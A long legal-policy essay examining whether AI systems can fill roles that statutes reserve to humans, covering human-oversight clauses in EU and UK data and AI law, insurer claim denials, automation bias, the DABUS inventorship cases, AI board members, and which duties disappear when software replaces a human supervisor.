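A human-in-the-loop clause requires that a human take part in, approve or be able to override an automated decision. The doctors who check AI-written prescription renewals in Utah, for example, have a job that would not exist without the software. Lawmakers gave most other roles to humans because nothing else could fill them, but a legislature that writes a human-in-the-loop clause already knows that a machine can do the work and wants a human to look at the result.

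Such clauses are therefore poor candidates for a legal fiction. When a traffic act deems a driving system to be the driver, the system still drives the car, but a statute that deems one AI system to be the human who checks another may remove the check that the legislature wanted. A British court following *Fowler* would ask what the clause is for, and often its purpose is to ensure that a human does the checking.

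Some clauses require review only to catch errors, and a well-built machine might do that better than a tired clerk. Others are meant to provide someone who can make an exception, listen to the person affected and answer for the outcome.

Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends refusing to pay for a patient's MRI scan. A second AI system, built by a different company, reviews the medical record and makes the same recommendation. Whether the second review satisfies the law may depend on the statute's wording, which might require oversight by a "natural person", "meaningful human involvement" or review by a "qualified" professional.

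### Natural persons in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

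Under this wording, the second AI system in the MRI example does not meet the requirement, because no court could plausibly read "natural person" to include a machine. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

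For most other systems, the Act regulates who oversees them more strictly than how often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. Article 14 doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A company could have a second AI system check every case while a trained employee watches for problems, provided the employee can understand and override what the systems do.

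These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those inside other products from August 2, 2028, as Leaseurope (2026) reports.

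### A credit score that was already a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

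The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" at the end. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German judges who referred the case had observed that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The court was also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if calculating the score did not count as a decision.

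In the MRI case, an employee who refuses every scan that both AI systems recommend refusing probably hasn't provided any human review that counts under *SCHUFA*. The second system might make the insurer's position worse, because its agreement with the first gives the employee one more reason not to check the recommendation.

Some courts have also required evidence of what the human did. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic.

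In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that would confirm that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was part of a wider package that member states disagreed about, and it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Britain's power to say when a human was involved

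Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows organisations to automate most significant decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules have applied in full since February 5, 2026. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as medical records, so the insurer in the MRI example would usually need the patient's explicit consent or specific legal grounds to rely on two AI systems alone.

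These rules apply only when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement", so an organisation has an incentive to exaggerate what its staff do in order to avoid the rules. When a minister introduced the bill in the House of Lords, she complained that the old law had led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets a demanding standard for human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that, for every decision, a trained person should consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Designing the system is not enough, and neither is spot-checking, which leaves some people's cases unchecked. In *Rogers and Shaw*, the judges accepted tax notices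 for which HMRC's officers had done little more than those two things, but they were deciding whether officers had authorised the notices, not whether anyone had considered each taxpayer.

Most employers who use automated recruitment tools told the ICO that their managers made the decisions, but the evidence often showed otherwise. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Successful and rejected applicants can therefore have different legal rights after the same process.

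An AI reviewer cannot supply the human part of "meaningful human involvement". But the new Article 22D(1), added by the 2025 Act, lets the Secretary of State write deeming clauses into regulations, so that certain kinds of decision must be treated as having, or as lacking, meaningful human involvement.

Ministers could use this power to protect people, for instance by declaring that a manager who only glances at a score is not involved. They could also weaken the rules by treating a lender whose staff review one refusal in twenty as having meaningful human involvement in all of them. The other nineteen applicants would then lose their right to ask for a human, because the law would treat them as having had one already. Like the old rule about children born outside marriage, this legal fiction would harm people without deceiving anyone.

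It's less likely that ministers could lawfully treat an AI system's review as human involvement. Article 22D(1) sets no express limit, but the power exists to clarify what counts as human involvement as technology changes, and a court would probably object to regulations that applied the term to a process with no human in it.

The legal charity Public Law Project wanted Parliament to set a minimum standard for human reviewers that no regulation could lower. Its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* recommended that the reviewer must always have the necessary competence, training, authority and understanding of the data. The charity pointed out that Baroness Jones had proposed almost the same wording for an earlier bill when her party was in opposition. She became a minister and took the 2025 Act through the Lords, but the Act includes no such minimum.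 Both Houses must approve any regulations but normally cannot amend them.

Ministers do not appear to have used the power so far. They have made other regulations requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO's guidance was still in draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. In October the ICO asked companies for evidence about AI agents to help it write the code (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

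The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Its rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to a decision if a human had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could have stepped in but never did would apparently satisfy this test.

### Doctors who refused claims in a second

American insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large health insurer, had a system that matched patients' diagnoses against lists of tests and procedures the company would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and a doctor signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

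Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. But patients could still receive the bill. Many states already expected a doctor to make these decisions, and at Cigna a doctor had formally made them.

Legislatures have since passed many laws on the use of AI in these reviews. California's 2024 law allows only a doctor or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's 2025 law requires a medical director to individually review each such denial. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes several laws from 2026, which differ in how well they would deal with a hurried doctor or a second AI system.

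| State | What the 2026 law requires | A doctor who approves in one second | A second AI system as the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | A healthcare professional must review the medical record before an insurer relies solely on AI to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed | Not enough if the doctor never opened the record | Not enough |
| Washington | Only licensed or qualified health professionals may refuse advance approval, and insurers may not rely solely on AI | Arguable | Not enough, because the insurer would still rely solely on AI |
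| Georgia | A licensed healthcare provider must review and approve an AI system's refusal | Arguable | Only if the state licensed AI systems or their operators as providers |
| Utah | A healthcare professional must use independent medical judgement that AI does not dictate | Not enough, but hard to prove | Not enough |

"Qualified" is the wording easiest to read as including a machine. If a statute said only that a "qualified reviewer" must approve each refusal, an insurer could argue that an AI system with a strong test record is qualified, much as NHTSA accepted that software could be a driver. Washington's rule against relying solely on AI rules out that argument. Without such a rule, a judge would have to decide whether "qualified" means only skilled or also answerable to a licensing board.

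The meaning of "licensed" depends on other legislation. Delaware has banned the licensing of any nonhuman entity as a doctor or nurse. The Cicero Institute's model bill, by contrast, would license companies that provide AI clinicians. Legislators introduced versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither was likely to advance that year because both legislatures had already adjourned, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). If Georgia adopted the bill, it could remove its own safeguard without mentioning it, because an insurer might argue that a licensed AI company was now the "licensed healthcare provider" who must approve refusals. That argument would have some basis, since the bill treats the company as a provider under various state laws, including those on payment.

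None of the wordings in the table sets a minimum time for a review. Maryland takes a different approach and requires insurers to report every quarter how many refusals they issue and whether they used AI. The state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise in refusals. Totals for each reviewer would be even more useful, because a regulator without medical training could use them to spot cases like that of the Cigna doctor who refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

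### How well people check machines

Laws like these assume that people assigned to oversee a machine can spot its mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because officials can justify adopting faulty algorithms by pointing to the human as the safeguard.

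The main difficulty is **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and under 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

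Explaining an AI system's advice to human reviewers may not help much. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and scans. They were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower with advice from a deliberately biased AI system, and about nine points lower when they were also shown what the system had based its answer on. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can even increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out.

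People also have trouble noticing unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system, but someone can know about this tendency and still not see which recommendations are wrong.

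The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they already thought well of AI. Cigna's system likewise made it very easy for doctors to refuse a batch of claims, while a doctor who wanted to approve a claim would have had to look into it.

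In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those they did at work, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in. Professionals who care about the result probably check more carefully, but the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task and still made many more mistakes when the suggestions were wrong.

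Organisations can improve oversight by making reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested techniques like this on 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance, although participants liked them less than the less effective designs. The method also takes longer, which reduces the savings that led the organisation to automate.

Green would prefer to require an agency to show that its proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before using an algorithm. An insurer could test its doctors by slipping some plainly wrong recommendations into their queues, as airports test screeners by projecting fake images of weapons onto baggage scans. A doctor who spent a second on each claim would miss nearly all of these errors.

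### The human who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch the machine's errors may still be useful to the company as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even when the operator had little control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

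The best-known example is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when its own software was in control. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

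A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also faulted Uber for poor safety planning and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch an automated system for hours.

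Vasquez bore some responsibility, since a safety driver who watched the road might well have saved Herzberg. But Uber had designed a system that depended on a bored human reacting within seconds, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

Oversight clauses can also expose reviewers in an office to blame for mistakes they have little power to prevent. If a statute requires a doctor's independent judgement, a wrong refusal may put the doctor's licence at risk, even though the insurer decides how many claims the doctor must review each day. Article 26 of the AI Act handles this better by making the organisation responsible for giving its overseers enough training, authority and support. A company that assigned one clerk to 5,000 decisions a day would have trouble blaming the clerk for errors.

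### Should AI systems check other AI systems?

The Cigna case is also a good argument for AI reviewers. At five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 refusals would have taken about 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for two months. An AI system could read every record in full for a fraction of the cost, without lapses caused by boredom. It could provide the check on every case that the ICO wants, although the ICO also wants a human to do the checking.

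Machines can also be more consistent than people. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters separately priced the same cases. Executives there expected the prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If whether a patient gets an MRI depends on which doctor reviews the file, the patient may not see much value in human review.

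Adding a human can even reduce accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses tended to occur on tasks where the AI was better than the people. As AI systems improve, a legislature that cares only about accuracy will find it harder to justify human review.

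AI reviewers may share the errors of the systems they check, which is the most serious objection to using them. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewing system from another supplier therefore provides less independence than it seems to. The same problem can arise with much simpler software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a second program that used the same income averages would have confirmed every false debt.

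An AI reviewer can also defer to its tools, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* applies research on automation bias to language models that audit software for security flaws, and examines whether they rely too heavily on reports from an older scanning program. It also tests remedies borrowed from studies of people, including making the model commit to its own answer first.

Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent. The doctors who refused claims for Cigna, for example, worked for the company. But unlike an AI system that an insurer buys and configures, a doctor has a career outside the company to protect, and can refuse to sign, complain to a regulator or testify in court about pressure to work faster. Investigators can examine an AI system's logs and settings, which may be more reliable than a doctor's memory, but only if the company has kept them.

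Patients may also want a person they can question. An AI system can answer a patient's questions at any hour, more patiently than most insurance employees, though its explanation may not be the real reason for the refusal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the operator's judgement, and should also consider whether the affected person can understand, question and reshape the decision. By that standard, a human who can listen to an unusual case and has the authority to make an exception does much better than a machine, but one who clicks through refusals does no better.

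Most of the laws on insurers restrict only refusals, which leaves room for a compromise. Georgia expressly lets AI take part in decisions on advance approval and requires a licensed provider only for refusals. An insurer could therefore let a second AI system overturn the first one's refusals and approve those requests without asking a doctor. A doctor would review only the cases that both systems would refuse, and would have more time for each. The insurer would still have to stop the doctor from treating the systems' agreement as proof that a refusal is correct, perhaps by hiding their recommendations until the doctor has read the record and written down a decision.

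## Roles reserved to natural persons

An insurer that calls its AI system a "qualified reviewer" wants the system to count as filling a human role without a deeming clause. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has asked courts and patent offices around the world to treat his AI systems the same way. He says that one, DABUS, invented a food container and an emergency beacon, and that another, the Creativity Machine, made a picture on its own. He named DABUS as the inventor, the Creativity Machine as the author, and himself as the owner of the results. Almost every court that has considered these claims has rejected them.

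### Machines as inventors

The patent claim failed in the United States mainly because the Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit found nothing in the Act to suggest otherwise. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor, which Thaler had done on DABUS's behalf.

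Thaler pointed out that the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that "whoever" can include companies. The court replied that "whoever" must still meet the definition of an inventor. It had previously held that companies can't be inventors either, although they can own patents.

The British statute defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using the word "individual". In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin therefore relied on the structure of the Act, which allows a patent to be granted to the inventor, to someone with a better claim, such as the inventor's employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Any right to a patent must derive from a human inventor, and Thaler had insisted that no human inventor existed.

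Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Kitchin answered that this doctrine covers new physical property produced by existing physical property, and that the design of a container is not a physical thing.

An Australian judge accepted an AI system, DABUS, as an inventor in 2021. He reasoned that "inventor", like "computer" or "dishwasher", can describe a person or a thing that does the job. An appeal court unanimously reversed him the next year. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks little more than the paperwork.

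### Machines as authors

The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the D.C. Circuit had to infer the word's meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as a work exists, so the author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or widower. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. Judge Patricia Millett concluded that these provisions make sense only if authors are human.

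She conceded that none of these features is essential. Childless people can be authors, and married women could be authors in the nineteenth century even though the law did not let them own copyrights.

Thaler's best counterexample was the company. The Act says that an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates at work, even though a company, like a machine, can't leave a widow. Millett replied that "considered" does "the critical work", because a human creates the work and the law immediately transfers the authorship to the employer. In other words, Congress chose to treat employers as authors, and a court can't extend that treatment to machines, which Congress didn't include.

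This reply is convincing as a reading of the statute. But it also shows that a legislature can get around the problem of life spans and widows without much difficulty, because Congress gave companies' works a fixed term of 95 or 120 years.

The US Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling stands, but the Court can still consider the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

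Thaler might have done better if he had claimed from the start to be the author and inventor himself. In the copyright case, he argued that he was the author because he had built and used the Creativity Machine, but he raised the argument too late and the D.C. Circuit did not consider it. Kitchin wrote that the British case might well have ended differently if Thaler had said he invented the products using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

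This gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their own part in an invention. The British patent office does not investigate plausible statements about who invented something, so it would probably have accepted Thaler's application if he had named himself as the inventor. A rival could still challenge the patent later, but few outsiders know how much of an invention came from a machine.

### Reasons of text and reasons of principle

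The reasons in these judgments mostly concern the wording of particular statutes, which legislatures can change. Kitchin agreed with a lower-court judge that Parliament would have to amend the Act for patents to cover machines' inventions. He said the case was not about whether such inventions should be patentable. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative.

The judgments give fewer reasons of principle. One is that copyright exists to encourage people to create things, and Millett noted that machines do not respond to economic incentives. Thaler answered that the people who build and run the machines do. Millett thought those people already had enough incentive, since they can claim copyright in works they make with AI's help. That incentive is weaker for someone whose system really does work alone.

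Another reason is that a patent or copyright needs an owner. If Congress declared DABUS an inventor and did nothing else, the patent would belong to an AI system, which cannot own property, sell a licence or sue for infringement. Congress would need a second provision giving the patent to a person.

The US Constitution may set a further limit. It lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors", and the Copyright Office argued that these authors must be human. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the point. If the Office is right, Congress could not use this power to protect a work that no human helped create, even with a deeming clause.

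The need for an owner also helps to explain why NHTSA could accept software as a car's driver while the courts rejected it as an inventor. Driving consists mostly of tasks that a driver can perform without owning anything, whereas being an inventor matters in law mostly because of the rights it brings. The Thaler rulings are therefore weaker authority against letting a machine supervise a crane than against letting one receive property.

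### The human author of a computer's work

Since 1988, British copyright law has addressed the ownership problem by deeming a person, not the computer, to be the author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The author "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. If Thaler's picture qualified for protection under this section, the author would probably be Thaler.

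It can be hard to tell who made the arrangements. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that for a general-purpose AI system it will usually be whoever typed the prompt. But in a 2006 case about a pool video game, the judge, Kitchin, who ruled on DABUS in 2023, thought that the programmer, not the player, had made the arrangements for each image on the screen. A person who types "a sunset over Paris" arguably contributes less to the picture than a player does to a shot.

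Section 9(3) also conflicts with the requirement that these works be original. Courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation and shows a "personal touch", a test that a work with no human author can hardly pass. The government doubts that a court would find that section 9(3) never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about share options in *Vermilion*.

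The section may not last much longer. During the 1987 debate in Parliament, a minister said it would let people invest in AI with confidence, but machines can now generate text and pictures so cheaply that investors may not need the encouragement. The government decided in 2022 to keep the protection, but in March 2026 it proposed removing it unless further monitoring shows that it has value. In the government's online survey, 78% of those who answered this part opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI said removal would not affect it, but 41% of those who answered a separate question expected removal to harm their own organisation.

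The section remains law for now because removing it would require legislation. The wider policy has stalled. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of October 13, committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained that it was unclear which minister was in charge of AI and copyright, and that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take.

### Company directors and companies run by code

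Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule requiring all directors to be natural persons, with exceptions, but ten years later ministers had not brought it into force. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it can't be a director under either set of rules.

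These rules do not stop a human director from always voting as an AI system recommends. A British director who did so would meet the natural-person requirement but would probably breach a separate duty to exercise independent judgement. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care. But the statute describes the expert as a "person", so a director who relied on software might have to cite the people who built or tested it as the experts.

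Limited liability companies have looser rules, because the law generally lets their owners decide who manages them. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for companies that run partly or wholly on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. The original version let a company call itself "algorithmically managed" and put its smart contract in charge of management. A year later the legislature amended the law to give management to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts.

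Wyoming had never reserved the job of manager for humans, so it did not need to pretend that software was human. A company managed by software is still the legal person that owns property and pays debts, and it must have a registered agent in the state to receive lawsuits. But unless the company's documents say otherwise, its members owe it no fiduciary duties, meaning duties of loyalty and care. If a flaw in the code drains the company's funds, its creditors can sue it, but it will have no money to pay them, and the members may have no duty to make up the loss.

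### Kazakhstan's AI board member

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of its board "with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). The Kazakh lawyer Ospanov writes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* that the fund's sole shareholder, the government, appointed SKAI.

The fund treats SKAI as a director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people followed by SKAI, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, says the board "consists of eight people". But Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, and a shareholder's decision cannot override a statute. Unless a special rule exempts the fund, SKAI's vote probably has no legal force.

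Whether SKAI is a director would matter if the seven humans split four to three in favour of a deal and SKAI voted against it. If SKAI's vote counts, the result is a tie, and the deal fails unless the chair has a casting vote. If it doesn't count, the deal passes. Anyone unhappy with the outcome would have a reason to ask a court to decide.

SKAI's actual job may be more modest. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the Samruk-Kazyna fund's annual report, appears to describe it as analysing data and preparing recommendations. A board can use software for that without giving it a seat. If SKAI's advice leads to a bad investment, the fund can seek compensation only from the human directors, since SKAI has no money and owes no duties.

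### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of awarding government contracts to private firms. He hoped this would prevent corruption.

The presidential decree that followed did not make Diella a minister. It gives Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the translation by AI World, a news site. The president's office said it had appointed only the prime minister that day, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*.

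The German broadcaster DW reports that Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. An ordinary statute deeming Diella a minister would therefore be open to challenge. Rama's party would struggle to amend the constitution alone. It won 83 seats in parliament, and The Independent reports that an amendment needs 93.

Rama is therefore legally responsible for Diella. Like section 9(3), the decree assigns responsibility for the machine's work to a specified kind of person. However, Rama may not accept the blame for a particular contract, and a firm that lost a bid would probably have to sue the public body that awarded the contract.

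Judges were due to decide on June 2, 2026 whether Diella, Albania's virtual minister, is compatible with the constitution, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing the government. She told DW that nobody informed her the avatar would become a minister, and that people have called her "Minister Diella" in public.

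### Arbitrators

Companies often agree to have an arbitrator decide their disputes instead of a judge. Since they can choose almost anyone, they might want to choose an AI system. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person with legal capacity, and French law requires a natural person in domestic cases. If the parties name an organisation, French law lets it organise the arbitration but not decide the dispute.

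Neither the French rule for international arbitration nor England's Arbitration Act 1996 expressly requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. But the English Act says that an arbitrator's authority is personal and "ceases on his death", and a judge who reasoned like Millett could treat that as a sign that Parliament had humans in mind. Parties who chose an AI arbitrator would risk losing the main advantage of arbitration, which is an award that courts in most countries will enforce. If a court at the place of arbitration set the award aside, courts elsewhere could refuse to enforce it.

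The American Arbitration Association has avoided the problem by having a human arbitrator review and issue the awards that its "AI arbitrator" drafts. It began offering the system in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Parties who want no human at all could sign a contract that makes the system's answer binding on them. If the loser then refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract.

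### Laws against AI personhood

North Dakota, like Utah and Idaho, denies AI legal personhood. In 2023 it amended its general definition of "person" to exclude artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. These laws could seem to rule out deeming clauses too.

Statutes that deny legal personhood to AI mostly do not prevent the law from assigning a role to an AI system, because a machine can fill a role without becoming a person, as driving systems do in Utah. Even if a role came too close to personhood, the legislature could pass a new statute permitting it, and courts usually give effect to a later, more specific rule over an earlier general one.

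The laws restrict agencies and courts more than legislatures. Suppose a North Dakota statute requires "a qualified person" to inspect lifts. If an agency wanted to approve an AI inspector by interpretation, as NHTSA approved a software driver, it would have to contend with the state's definition of "person". The legislature could still provide that an approved AI system "satisfies the inspection requirement". That wording would be safer than "is deemed to be a qualified person", which would invite an argument about whether the legislature meant to override the definition.

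A ban on AI systems in a particular role is a much stronger obstacle than a denial of legal personhood. Delaware bans the licensing of nonhuman entities as doctors or nurses, so a regulator there cannot license an AI nurse. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would both deny AI systems personhood and forbid them to serve as company directors, officers or managers. The second provision would bar an AI director even if everyone agreed that it was not a person.

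## Which duties pass to someone else and which disappear

When a law lets an AI system fill a human role, some of the human's duties pass to someone else and others disappear. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski writes that early debate about AI law focused on the "substitution effect", meaning what the law should do when an AI system replaces a human actor.

Sometimes the machine performs the duty, as a self-driving car does when it stops at a red light. In other cases the duty passes to a responsible entity, a person or company that the law holds answerable for what the system does. South Dakota, for example, lets prosecutors charge the owner of a self-driving car with the car's traffic violations.

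A duty can also change in kind. Suppose a human crane supervisor carelessly lets a lift go ahead in high wind, and the load falls on a passer-by. Under *respondeat superior*, the employer must pay even if it chose and trained the supervisor well. As the law stands, that doctrine doesn't cover an AI system's mistakes, so the passer-by would have to show that the firm was careless in choosing or running the system, or that the system was a defective product. In many American states, proving a defective design means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The passer-by would need engineers and test data to show that, whereas almost anyone on the site could testify that it was too windy to lift.

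The remaining possibility is that nobody owes the duty any more. The statute still contains it, but no court or regulator can hold anyone to it.

### The crane supervisor's duties, one by one

Singapore's lifting supervisors do work similar to that of the invented supervisor in the crane statute. According to WSH Asia's *Improving Lifting Safety through Upscaling Lifting Supervisor Competency*, they coordinate and supervise lifts, make sure the ground is sound and brief the team on the lifting plan. Before taking the role, they must take a safety course and have at least a year's experience of lifting operations (*Guide Book For Lifting Supervisors*, 2023).

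WSH Safety Resources Blog's *WSH (Operation of Cranes) Regulations 2011* (2023) reprints the regulation that assigns the plan to a "responsible person" rather than the lift's supervisor. Singapore Statutes Online's *Workplace Safety and Health (Operation of Cranes) Regulations 2011* (2011) defines that person as the crane operator's employer or the principal who directs the operator. This duty would not change if Singapore let software supervise lifts.

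The invented statute gives every duty to the "competent person". The table below assumes that a court lets the AI system supervise, sign and stop lifts but refuses to hold it criminally liable, and that no other law fills the gaps. The last three rows cover things that a human supervisor would bring to the job but the statute never mentions.

| What the supervisor must do | What happens to the duty | Result on the site |
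|---|---|---|
| Be competent | Moves to a responsible entity | Whoever seeks approval for the system must satisfy the regulator that it works |
| Watch the lift | Performed by the machine | The system watches every lift without getting bored |
| Sign the record | The machine makes the entry, but nobody vouches for it | Nobody risks a penalty if the entry is false |
| Stop an unsafe lift | Performed by the machine if it controls the crane | If the system can only sound an alarm, nobody has to act on it |
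| Report an injury | Performed by the machine if it detects the injury; otherwise nobody owes it | An injury that appears the next day may go unreported |
| Answer for the offence | Nobody owes it | The prosecutor has no supervisor to charge |
| Take care not to hurt people nearby | Changes in kind | A victim must prove a careless firm or a defective product |
| Explain an accident afterwards | Changes in kind | Investigators rely on logs instead of a witness |
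| Refuse an unlawful order | Nobody owes it | Refusal depends on how the developer built the system |

The machine takes over most of the visible work, so the site may well look safer. The duties that disappear are mainly those that matter after something has gone wrong or when someone wants to break the rules. Injury reporting is the easiest of these to restore, and Britain already makes employers report serious workplace injuries.

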